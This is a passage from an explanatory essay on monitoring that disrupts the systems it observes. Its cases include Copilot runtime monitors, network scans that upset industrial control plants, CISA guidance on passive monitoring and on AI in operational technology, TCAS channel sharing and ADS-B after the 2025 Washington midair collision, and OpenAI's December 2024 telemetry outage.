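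### Monitors in reserved time

A monitor can also have a place of its own in the schedule. NASA, the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace have developed Copilot, a language for writing such monitors, since 2008. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012), in *Copilot*, set four requirements for it:

- Function: the monitor must not change what the program does, unless the program has violated its specification.
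- Certification: adding the monitor must not make it onerous to certify the program again.
- Timing: the monitor must not interfere with the program's timing.
- Size, weight and power: the monitor must fit within the vehicle's limits, which can mean a processor with only a few kilobytes of memory.

Copilot leaves the program's source code unchanged, whereas many monitoring tools insert checks throughout it. Its monitors read the program's variables at fixed moments, either in free slots in the schedule or from a second processor. The code that Copilot generates always needs the same amount of time and memory, so engineers can calculate its worst-case effect before the flight. A new certification is still needed. In *Copilot*, an earlier paper on the language, Pike, Goodloe and colleagues (2010) claimed only that the process may become less onerous.

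One of the rules in that paper requires an engine to shut off if its temperature rises by more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. The monitor reads the temperature every 0.1 seconds, so it misses a spike that starts and ends between two readings. Bad timing can also make a faulty program look correct. Suppose a variable should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1, but the program produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. A monitor that reads the second value twice records 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and reports no error. A monitor that skips a value can raise an alarm about a program that is working properly.

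To deal with this, Copilot's designers assume that the program and the monitor share a clock and a fixed schedule. Every alarm then indicates a real fault, though the fault may be in the monitor or the synchronization. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because a program can run off schedule and still hold the expected values whenever the monitor samples them.

Brief faults can injure people. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 on its way to Perth pitched down and lost about 200 metres in 20 seconds, and 14 people went to hospital. Pike and colleagues trace the accident to the unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data. The unit appears to have had a transient fault, which the autopilot's fault-management software did not detect. Whether a sampling monitor would have caught it depends on which values the monitor read, how often it read them, and how long the faulty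 values lasted.

Copilot has since moved from research into use. According to the project's website, NASA's Langley Research Center uses it to monitor drone test flights. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* describes how Copilot became an official NASA engineering tool whose monitors the agency can certify as safety-critical. That certification covers the monitor's code, but engineers still have to write the rules, and a monitor cannot detect a fault that no rule describes.

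### Watching from outside the processor

Engineers can move the observer into separate hardware so that it doesn't compete with the program for processor time. Some tools for AI agents similarly record from outside the agent's own process. Many processors have a trace port, a set of pins through which a dedicated circuit sends out a compressed record of the instructions as they run. The program contains no extra code, so its timing stays almost the same. This approach, passive observation, is the closest of the three responses to neutral observation.

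The difficulty with hardware tracing is the volume of data. Pathfinder's processor ran at about 22 million cycles a second. At one instruction per cycle and one bit of trace per instruction, a processor of that speed would produce 22 megabits of trace a second. Dr. Dobb's reports that Pathfinder sent home about 1.2 gigabits of data in its first month on the surface. The trace would reach that size in less than a minute. Hardware tracing is therefore most useful in a laboratory, or with a buffer that keeps only the last moments before a fault. Instruction traces also often omit the data the program was processing, so they can show that it took the wrong branch without showing the sensor reading that caused it to.

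Other hardware monitors record the traffic between components. The 2010 Copilot paper cites monitors that researchers had built on reprogrammable chips to check the traffic on a computer's internal bus without adding overhead to the software. Copilot itself can now generate hardware monitors (Scott, 2024, *Copilot*). But a bus monitor records only what crosses the bus, and Huselius warns that putting a whole system on one chip can hide many of its internal exchanges from outside. On Pathfinder, a monitor on the instrument bus would have recorded ordinary traffic and then a reset. It could not have shown which task held the lock, because the lock existed only in the computer's memory.

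## Industrial plants: network scans that moved a robot arm

An observer can disturb a control computer by sending it messages, without adding any code to it. Security staff in factories, power stations and pipeline companies send such messages when they scan a network to find out which devices are on it. The usual first step is a ping sweep, in which the scanner sends each address in a range a short message, called a ping, that asks for a reply. A reply means that a device is using that address. On an office network, a ping sweep rarely causes trouble.

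*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, describes three incidents in which a scan or security test disrupted a plant. During a ping sweep of a live network that controlled 9-foot robot arms, one arm swung 180 degrees, although its controller had been in standby. Someone was in the room, but out of the arm's reach. In a chip factory, a ping sweep to inventory devices froze a system that controlled production, which ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network, but they strayed into a part connected directly to the pipeline control system, and their test locked that system up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours, and its customers lost service.

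### Three short paragraphs of evidence

Duggan describes each incident in one short paragraph, with no date, place, manufacturer or source. RISI, an online database of industrial security incidents, lists all three incidents but gives the country as unknown. It dates the robot arm and wafer incidents to 1998 and the gas utility incident to 2002. *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* (Helms, Salazar and colleagues, 2017), a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, cites the same database but dates the gas utility incident to 2004. Its literature survey found that most papers reporting harm from scans referred back to the Sandia report, and that only RISI added any information about the three incidents.

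RISI also lists an IT audit that crashed controllers in the US food industry in 1995 and a ping sweep that disabled a firewall in the British petroleum industry in 2005. Scans have probably disrupted plants more than three times, but these records don't show how often it happens.

### Why a ping can stop a controller

Duggan gives three reasons why plant equipment is fragile. It stays in service much longer than office computers, so its processors are often generations out of date and easy to overload. Its networks are slow. Its network software may also contain errors that never show up in normal use, when a controller receives only a few kinds of message, but that could show up when a scanner sends it many other kinds.

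Scans can overload a device by taking up processor time, much as logging did on the flight computer. According to *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026), older devices run minimal network software on low-powered processors designed for a repeating control loop, and rapid polling floods them with interruptions. Suppose a controller starts its loop every 10 ms, the loop takes 7.5 ms, and handling one packet takes 1 ms. A scan that delivers 300 packets a second adds three packets to each cycle and brings the work to 10.5 ms, so the controller falls further behind with every cycle until the scan stops.

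A ping sweep can create such a load even though it addresses only a message or two to each device. Before the scanner pings an address on its local network, it broadcasts a request to find the device that holds that address, and every device has to read every broadcast.

Port scans put more strain on each device. A port is a numbered channel for one service, such as a web page or a stream of sensor readings. To open a connection, one computer sends a request, the other acknowledges it, and the first confirms. A common type of port scan sends only the first message, because the reply already shows whether the port is open. The device keeps a record of the unfinished connection until it times out, and too many of these records can leave it unable to answer genuine requests. Helms and colleagues describe another danger, which comes from scans that try to identify the service behind a port. The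 scanner often has to guess, so it may send a message the service does not understand. Software written for a private network, where programmers knew every message in advance, can crash when it receives an unexpected message.

*A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) lists the same two dangers, a packet sent to the wrong port and exhausted resources, and adds that either can put a controller into stop mode. That fits the freezes at the chip factory and the gas utility but does not explain why the robot arm moved. The controller may have processed a stray message as a command, or restarted in an active state, but Duggan gives no cause.

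### Finding devices without scanning them

Duggan recommends getting the same information without sending any traffic to a working control system.

| Goal | Usual method on an office network | Substitutes in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Find the devices | Ping sweep | Read the address tables in switches; read routers' configuration files and route tables; trace the wires by hand; listen passively |
| Find the services they run | Port scan | List the open ports on the machine itself; scan a duplicate or test system |
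| Find known weaknesses | Vulnerability scan | Read the software versions on the machine and look them up in a public list of flaws; scan a duplicate or test system |

Each substitute leaves gaps. A switch's address table shows which devices have recently sent traffic through it, so a device that sends nothing for a few minutes usually drops out. Router files describe how engineers set up the network, which may differ from what people have plugged in since. Tracing wires can find silent devices, but it is slow in a large plant and reveals nothing about their software. Running a command on a machine to list its ports sends no network traffic, but it takes a little processor time, and many simple controllers cannot run it.

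Testing on a duplicate system removes the risk to the plant, but the duplicate costs money and predicts how the original will react only if its hardware, software version and workload match. Whatever the method, Duggan wants operators to know that a test is under way. If the process can be run by hand, people who know how to do so must be present.

### How taps and one-way links work

Passive listening has become the standard substitute for scanning. An engineer can do this by inserting a device called a tap into a network cable. In an optical fibre, the tap is a splitter that diverts part of the light to the monitor and lets the rest continue. The splitter needs no power and doesn't delay the messages, but fitting it means briefly disconnecting the cable. Alternatively, an engineer can set an existing switch to copy its traffic to a spare socket, called a mirror port. This doesn't require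 disconnecting the cable, but an overloaded switch may drop some of the copies.

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, the plant's side has a light source but no detector, and the outside has a detector but no light source. No stolen password or software bug can reverse the link, so an attacker who takes over the monitoring system cannot use it to send anything into the plant.

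The drawback of a diode is that no data can come back through it. Most network connections depend on acknowledgements, so a computer on each side has to stand in for the machine on the other. The sender cannot detect lost messages, so it may have to send important data more than once. People outside who see a pump overheating cannot use the link to stop it. They need staff inside the plant or a second channel, which needs its own protection. A diode also does not protect records once they are outside, where they can leak as Mixpanel's did.

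### What listening misses

*Clean Energy Cybersecurity Accelerator* (2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), compares listening and scanning on the same equipment. The team built a test network of 33 devices, modelled on a solar plant, a substation and a control centre, and examined it with runZero, a commercial tool. Active scans found 30 of the devices, while half an hour of listening found 23. Both totals include five virtual machines that ran the tool.

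Neither method found three protective relays, devices that disconnect a power line when they detect a fault. These relays used serial cables behind another device and had no network address of their own. Listening missed seven more devices:

- A relay, a security gateway, a time server and a log server sent no traffic during the test.
- Two switches passed on other devices' messages without adding anything that identified themselves.
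- A relay in the solar plant talked only to a nearby controller, so its messages never crossed the firewall where the tool was listening.

Listening for longer would probably not have helped much, because the devices that communicated regularly did so several times a minute. A second listening point inside the solar plant might have found the last relay.

Listening also revealed less about the devices it found. The active scans identified the operating systems of 24 devices, while listening identified the operating system of one. A tap can't detect a setting that never crosses the network, such as an alarm limit stored in a controller. Ordinary scans miss much of this too. Helms and colleagues point out that a scan that logs in to each device can list installed patches and software that doesn't use the network, but someone first has to set up the accounts. The clear advantage of listening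 is that it shows which devices communicate with each other and what they exchange.

Even monitoring that only listens can add network traffic. In NREL's test, the tool sent about 1.2 megabytes of reports to its central server in half an hour, not counting the mirrored copies of traffic sent to the listening software through network tunnels.

### The case for careful scanning

A silent device may belong to an intruder. NREL tested this case by loading a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with software that hackers use and plugging it into the substation network. The next active scan found it and raised an alert. A tap would not have detected it until it sent data.

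NREL ran each test five times, and its scans did not disrupt any device or process. With default settings, a scan took just under four minutes and added about 34 megabytes of traffic, most of it in the control centre. A "conservative" profile, meant to be gentler on fragile devices, used fewer types of probe but added more traffic, about 39 megabytes in three minutes. An operator worried about a slow network should therefore measure the load instead of relying on the label. The tool limits how fast it sends packets to any one device and treats known fragile devices differently, so the results are weak evidence about cruder scanners. NREL also cautions against generalising from its sample of devices.

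Helms and colleagues tested 38 devices at three US national laboratories, using both gentle scans of the kind utilities already run and deliberately invasive ones. The only device that failed was a protective relay, which stopped communicating over the network after an invasive scan until someone switched it off and on again. It ran VxWorks, the operating system that Pathfinder used. The researchers eventually found they could reliably lock it up by scanning one port and then the port for VxWorks's debugging service. But two older devices with the same operating system did not fail, and the cause remained unclear.

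Before the researchers found that sequence, they could not trigger the failure reliably. The relay locked up during one series of 50 scans of a single port, but kept working through 71 scans when they repeated the test. So a scan may still be unsafe in the plant even if a duplicate has passed it dozens of times.

Helms and colleagues conclude that active scanning does not deserve its bad reputation. Both utilities they interviewed scanned their networks routinely and had seen only limited problems. The evidence is good for gentle scans of modern equipment, but weaker than the total of 38 devices suggests. Even with no harm to any of the 38, the true failure rate for gentle scans could be as high as about 8 per cent, and a large plant may have hundreds of devices. Only three of the 38 counted as legacy equipment, and for those the team checked that the network port and front panel still responded,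 but not whether measurements stayed accurate or outputs stayed unchanged. If a scan had made one of these three devices switch something on, as apparently happened with the robot arm, the checks could have missed it.

The researchers also report an argument from their discussions with industry that if a scan can crash a device, the fault is in the device and an attacker could exploit it. This is a good reason to scan equipment on a test bench, as they recommend, but a weaker reason to scan a running plant, because the scan could cause a crash that an attacker might never have caused.

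Their results suggest that a plant can reasonably listen continuously and scan occasionally, after repeated trials on a test device. The scan should be slow and run at a quiet time, with operators ready to step in and each device checked before, during and after. Helms and colleagues also proposed a public database of which scans are safe on which devices. Five years later, *A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* reported that detailed safety information was still missing for the tools it covered.

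### What US agencies advise in 2026

Official advice remains close to Duggan's. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026) with four other federal bodies. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. Under zero trust, engineers assume an intruder is already inside the network and check every request for access. This requires a full inventory of devices, which makes the choice between listening and scanning more pressing.

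CISA treats passive monitoring as the norm for inventories and warns that typical active scanning may take a legacy device offline. It accepts scans that use the plant's own control protocols or cover newer components. This is sensible, given that most of the devices in the Livermore tests were modern.

For monitoring, the guide recommends taps or mirror ports, and data diodes to separate parts of the network. The monitoring system should ideally add no new points of failure, which may mean giving it a separate network. Logs of privileged sessions should leave the plant by a route that outsiders cannot use to control the plant. CISA is more cautious about installing security software on controllers, because it can slow low-powered devices and may breach the manufacturer's warranty.

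Taps work well in plants partly because most of these networks use neither authentication nor encryption, as CISA notes. Anyone listening, including an intruder, can read the messages. Encrypting them would stop an intruder from reading them, but it would also stop the monitor unless it had the keys.

CISA describes two ways to detect trouble in this traffic. A monitor can learn normal behaviour from a sample period and flag departures from it, or engineers can specify valid behaviour in advance. The first method needs a sample that covers every way the plant operates. If the sample contains no maintenance shutdown, for example, the first shutdown may look like an attack. CISA considers operators' help essential for reducing such false alarms.

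### AI systems that watch the plant

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide by nine agencies from seven countries, covers adding AI to this equipment, for example a model that predicts when a generator will fail. The agencies prefer that the plant push the necessary data, or a summary of it, out to the model, so that the model has no permanent connection into the plant. For data sent to a business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a temporary store with an audit record.

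Gathering the data in one place creates another risk, because attackers can use it to plan more precise damage. A safe one-way link out of the plant does not remove this risk. The guide gives priority to network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for a long time. Pressure and temperature readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer.

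An AI monitor that sends nothing to the machines can also cause harm through the people who read its alarms. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators, add to their mental workload and can lead to needless shutdowns or safety incidents. They advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, a company might have 100 generators that each fail once every five years, and a model that assesses each one daily. If the model wrongly predicts a failure in 1 per cent of its assessments, it produces about 365 false alarms a year. Even if it also catches all 20 real failures, about 95 per cent of its alarms are false, and staff who learn to ignore them may ignore a real one.

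The guide's generator example therefore requires that false alarms be rare and that each alarm come with enough context for staff to act on it. It also limits data collection to 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth.

CISA and its partners say that people remain responsible for safety and that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant. They want operators involved in critical decisions and urge particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They also advise plants to log the AI's inputs and outputs, and to record its actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

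If the AI fails or its performance drops below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Engineers need to plan in advance how to bypass the AI and add the steps to their existing emergency procedures. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment manually. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

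## Aircraft collision avoidance: surveillance that fills the shared radio channel

Over a busy city, dozens of aircraft query one another every second on a shared radio channel. The queries come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The operators of the scanner whose ping sweep moved the robot arm could have left it switched off, but none of these aircraft can safely stop querying. The US Congress required TCAS on larger airliners after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. Safety studies during its development estimated that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%.

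### How one aircraft finds another

TCAS sends its queries at 1,030 MHz. A transponder, a radio that answers such queries automatically, replies at 1,090 MHz. The time between query and reply gives the distance:

range = speed of light × (time to reply − the transponder's fixed delay) / 2

For an aircraft 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away, the signals take about 124 microseconds to travel there and back. The reply usually includes the other aircraft's altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. TCAS divides the range by the closing speed to estimate the time left until closest approach, which is 30 seconds for two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots.

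TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that the aircraft don't both climb. TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off.

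Newer transponders have individual addresses, so TCAS can query them one at a time. Older ones all answer the same query, and their replies overlap if the aircraft are at similar distances. TCAS separates these replies using whisper-shout. It sends a weak query, then progressively stronger ones, each preceded by a pulse that silences most of the aircraft that have already answered. A full sequence takes up to 83 queries a second.

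### Why every query has a shared cost

A transponder can handle only one query at a time. Aviation standards define its occupancy as the time from detecting a signal that seems to need a response, or starting its own transmission, until it can answer another query. Air traffic control radars use the same two frequencies as TCAS, so a transponder that is busy with a query from a nearby aircraft may miss one from the ground.

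If each aircraft queried all the others once a second, 10 aircraft would send 90 queries a second and 50 would send 2,450. Each TCAS unit gathers information to protect its own aircraft, but its queries take up time on other aircraft's transponders. An airline that raised the power of its units would detect traffic from further away, but would make it harder for controllers and other aircraft to detect traffic.

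### How aircraft share the channel

TCAS controls this load through interference limiting. Every eight to ten seconds, each unit broadcasts its address in a message that needs no reply. Other units within about 30 nautical miles use these messages to count n, the number of equipped aircraft nearby. Each unit then reduces the power or rate of its own queries until it meets three conditions set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, in Annex 10, Volume IV. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications Volume IV* (2026) adopts that volume into national rules.

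- Load on other transponders: Σ (p/250)^α < the smaller of 280/(1 + n) and 11/α²
- Load on the aircraft's own transponder: Σ m < 0.01
- Unwanted replies: (1/B) × Σ (P/250) < the smaller of 80/(1 + n) and 3

Each sum covers the queries that one unit sends in a second. p is the power of a query in watts, so a 250-watt query counts as one. m is the time in seconds for which TCAS blocks its own aircraft's transponder while sending a query. The last condition covers only queries to older transponders, where P is the power of a query and B is a correction that depends on the antenna's beam.

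The figure of 280 limits the queries that any one transponder receives each second. If each query occupies the transponder for about 35 microseconds, 280 queries take 9.8 milliseconds, or roughly 1 per cent of every second. The condition on the aircraft's own transponder allows another 1 per cent. Together they make up the 2 per cent limit that *MIT Lincoln Laboratory TCAS Surveillance Performance* (Rose, Panken and colleagues, 2010) gives for the combined effect of all TCAS queries.

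The exponent α, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, reflects how the nearby aircraft are spread out. If they are spread evenly over an area, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number inside it, and α is 1. If they are lined up along the approach to an airport, doubling the radius only doubles the number, and α is 0.5. In the second case, reducing the range excludes fewer aircraft, so a unit has to cut its power further to relieve the channel by the same amount.

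The table below shows how the first condition works when α is 1. It assumes that each aircraft would send the equivalent of 11 full-power queries a second if unrestricted, that full-power queries have a range of 30 nautical miles, and that each aircraft cuts the power of all its queries equally. Range is proportional to the square root of power, so a quarter of the power gives half the range.

| Equipped aircraft nearby (n) | Allowance per aircraft, in full-power queries a second | Total for the group | Approximate range, in nautical miles |
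|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 121 | 30 |
| 24 | 11 | 275 | 30 |
| 55 | 5 | 280 | 20 |
| 99 | 2.8 | 280 | 15 |

Beyond about 25 aircraft, the group's total stops growing and each additional aircraft reduces everyone's share. Each unit works out its own share from its own count, without a central computer to divide up the channel, so the method depends on all units counting correctly and following the same rule.

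The standards adjust the rule where the danger differs. A unit on the ground triples its count of neighbours, so 20 count as 60 and its allowance drops from 11 to 4.6. Above 18,000 feet, where aircraft fly fast and need to detect each other from farther away, a unit calculates as if it had one neighbour, so it always keeps the full 11. Messages that coordinate an escape manoeuvre go out at full power and do not count towards the limits on queries to other aircraft.

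TCAS also may not reduce its power below a set minimum, however crowded the channel becomes. In the terms of the first section, the designers accepted a larger A(o), the harm that observation adds, because further power cuts would have caused too large an increase in H(o), the harm from undetected dangers.

### Whether the limits work

Rose and colleagues tested the method by simulating air traffic that radars had recorded around six busy US airports, including Los Angeles and New York's JFK. They examined three months of traffic from 2009 and simulated the busiest hour at each airport. TCAS occupied transponders for around 2 per cent of the time, and rarely if ever for more than 3.5 per cent. Their analysis also indicated that even 5 per cent occupancy would have a negligible effect on US ground radars. That is plausible because a radar normally queries an aircraft several times as its beam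 sweeps past, so it can tolerate a missed reply.

The simulation also found that, in some places, interference limiting could reduce TCAS's range so far that it could no longer warn pilots in time. The designers had expected the deepest cuts only below 10,000 feet, where aircraft near busy airports may not exceed 250 knots. Two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed close at 500 knots, or about 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds. Just above 10,000 feet, TCAS might still be operating at reduced power while aircraft closed at up to 1,200 knots, or 10 nautical miles in the same time. Rose and colleagues called these areas a potential safety concern and left their extent to later work. The simulation used real radar tracks but assigned each aircraft's transmitter power and receiver sensitivity at random within the permitted limits, so the results show where problems could arise but not how often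 they did.

### Listening before asking

Aircraft can send fewer queries by using information that others already broadcast. With Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its position, usually from GPS, and transmits it about once a second along with its altitude and speed. Transmitting is called ADS-B Out, and receiving is called ADS-B In.

Hybrid surveillance combines these broadcasts with TCAS queries. While another aircraft is far away, TCAS follows its broadcasts and queries it once a minute to check them, instead of every five seconds as it would without hybrid surveillance. If the aircraft is close in either distance or altitude, TCAS checks the broadcasts every 10 seconds. Once it is close in both, TCAS returns to querying it every second.

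Suppose there are 30 aircraft within range: 24 far away, four close in one respect and two close in both. Ordinary TCAS would send them about 7.6 queries a second, assuming it queried the group of four every five seconds. Hybrid surveillance would send 2.8, a reduction of 63 per cent, and most of those queries would go to the two aircraft close in both respects, which matter most. The actual reduction depends on how many aircraft broadcast and how close together they fly. Aircraft that do not broadcast do not help reduce queries, because their neighbours must keep querying them.

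Hybrid surveillance is optional for the current version of TCAS, though the standards encourage it to relieve congestion. ACAS X, the newer alternative to TCAS, includes it. Listening adds no traffic, but the broadcasts it relies on use the channel and briefly occupy the transponders that send them.

The method also depends on accurate broadcasts. A faulty navigation unit can transmit the wrong position, and an attacker can broadcast a fake aircraft because ADS-B messages don't authenticate the sender. Active queries catch many of these errors because TCAS measures the range independently, and a fake aircraft has no transponder to reply. Under the standards, ACAS X must return to active queries if a broadcast fails this check, and may use only validated broadcasts when it recommends a manoeuvre. But an error that begins just after a check could go unnoticed for almost a minute. In that time,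 two aircraft closing at 600 knots would get almost 10 nautical miles closer.

Hybrid surveillance can also produce false alerts when it switches from listening to querying, according to ICAO's *Text of Proposed Amendment to the International Standards and Recommended Practices*. This is presumably because the two methods place the same aircraft in slightly different positions. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added a provision to reduce these alerts.

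### When being visible is a danger

Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up ADS-B broadcasts, and public flight-tracking websites do so constantly. This is mostly harmless for an airliner, but an enemy could use the broadcasts to target a military helicopter carrying officials or rehearsing an evacuation.

A 2018 agreement between the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, therefore let certain military aircraft fly without broadcasting. According to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026), Congress then wrote the exemption into the defence act for fiscal 2019. The crew of a silent aircraft gains the security, but everyone flying nearby bears some of the added risk.

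On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) attributes this to security concerns and notes that the crew were only on a training flight. The Army's own investigation, released in October 2026, found that the crew had permission to fly without broadcasting, but that the equipment had also failed. The Army has since begun inspecting the ADS-B settings on all 3,585 of its helicopters. Allowing helicopters to fly without broadcasting probably makes a broken transmitter harder to notice.

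Even without the broadcast, the helicopter's transponder still answered queries, controllers could see the helicopter on radar, and the jet's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the impact. But the aircraft collided at around 300 feet, and TCAS does not recommend manoeuvres below about 1,000 feet. Even if the helicopter had been broadcasting, the jet's pilots could have received the signal directly only with ADS-B In equipment, which US rules did not require.

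The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found much broader causes. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), it blames failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. According to the television station KEYT, the NTSB's statement of probable cause also cites the FAA's failure to review its routes and available data regularly or to act on earlier recommendations, and an overreliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

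AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists further factors: a blocked radio message to the helicopter, a crew flying above the route's published altitude, and the limits of the collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft. It adds that safety data had shown the weaknesses long before the accident. More broadcasts would not have fixed the route or made anyone act on that data.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy nevertheless told senators that the collision "wouldn't have occurred" under a Senate bill on ADS-B, according to Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026). Her claim is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because removing one of several causes can often prevent an accident. But the bill covered both transmitting and receiving, so her claim does not show that ADS-B Out alone would have prevented the collision.

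### What Congress may require

The security argument applies only to transmitting. A helicopter with ADS-B In can receive an airliner's position without revealing its own. The Army's lead investigator recommended using off-the-shelf receivers on all Army flights in heavy urban environments, and using ADS-B Out around Washington and the busiest commercial airports.

The Senate's ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In and let the FAA excuse aircraft from broadcasting only for "sensitive government missions". The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing budgetary burdens and "operational security risks", as Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, but the fast-track procedure required two thirds, which the bill would have reached if one member had switched from no to yes.

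In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. It covers more of the NTSB's recommendations but leaves more of the equipment rules to the FAA and gives the military more exemptions. It also restricts the use of ADS-B data for anything other than safety and efficient use of airspace. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told AVweb, in *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026), that this restriction removes a reason for private pilots to avoid the technology. As with the stored logs in earlier cases, people are less willing to accept a safety broadcast when others can use it to track or bill them.

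On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The Air Line Pilots Association wants the receivers built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, instead of on portable devices. A pilot looking down at a tablet is not looking out of the window, so a badly placed display could take up attention that the crew needs.

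The negotiators have not settled the rules for military aircraft, which were the main source of the Pentagon's objections. Some changes have gone ahead anyway. In May 2026 the FAA said it had stopped relying on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from aeroplanes near congested airports, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). Controllers there must now use radar to keep them apart.

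In early December the Army postponed its plan to resume helicopter training near the airport that month, after objections from lawmakers and the NTSB. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the Army now hopes to restart in January, though the FAA had not yet received a formal request. The November agreement is not yet law, and if Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start over.

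## OpenAI's December 2024 outage: telemetry that overloaded the system it measured

TCAS units send fewer or weaker queries as more aircraft gather around them. By contrast, on 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a telemetry service whose queries each caused more work the more machines it ran on. Within half an hour, the service had disrupted ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Full recovery took more than four hours.

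The telemetry service was part of a push to improve reliability, according to OpenAI's write-up of the outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). Few people depend on ChatGPT for their physical safety, but OpenAI manages its machines with widely used software, and the same failure could stop a service that people do depend on.

### Control plane, data plane and DNS

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines, called nodes, managed together by the open-source software Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane and a data plane. The control plane assigns programs to nodes, and engineers install, change or remove programs by sending requests to its API servers. The data plane runs the programs, such as a language model that answers users.

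If the control plane fails, the data plane should keep running the programs it already has. In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024) explains that a cluster in this state cannot take new code or recover automatically from a broken machine, but it can still serve users. Mauskop works for Render, a company that hosts other companies' software on Kubernetes.

At OpenAI, a failure could spread from the control plane to the data plane through DNS, the lookup service that turns a program's name into a network address. Programs on the data plane used DNS to find one another, and DNS depended on the API servers.

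### The afternoon of 11 December

OpenAI had tested the new service in a staging cluster on 10 December, the day before the outage, and found no problems.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change, which starts the automated deployment process |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | The first alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to notice; engineers identify the cause |
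| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The disruption peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

Engineers needed only three minutes to find the cause after the first alerts, but another 80 minutes to bring back the first cluster.

### Load that grows with the square of the cluster

The new service made every node send requests to the API servers, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. If n nodes each make a request that takes c × n units of work, the total is c × n². A cluster ten times larger therefore puts a hundred times the load on its API servers.

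A request from one node can take more work to answer in a larger cluster because of how Kubernetes stores its records. In Mauskop's example, a monitoring program requests a list of the programs running on its own node. The database behind the API servers does not index programs by node, so it has to read the record of every program in the cluster and discard those on other nodes. The API servers keep a cached copy of the records that can make this database read unnecessary, but developers can easily bypass it by accident. OpenAI did not say which request its service made.

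The table below uses invented figures to show the effect. It assumes that each node runs 20 programs and requests its list once a minute, and that the API servers can handle a million records a second.

| Nodes | Programs in the cluster | Records read per minute | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 33% |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 80 million | 133% |
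| 5,000 | 100,000 | 500 million | 833% |

On these figures, a 100-node staging cluster would show almost no effect, and the API servers would fail only in clusters of more than about 1,700 nodes. OpenAI likewise reports that the problem appeared only above a certain cluster size. Before the rollout, its engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use in every cluster, but not how much load it would put on the API servers, which all the nodes shared.

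Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) describes the outage as a case of saturation, in which a system reaches the limit of what it can handle. All the software can work correctly and pass its tests, because the failure appears only under full load.

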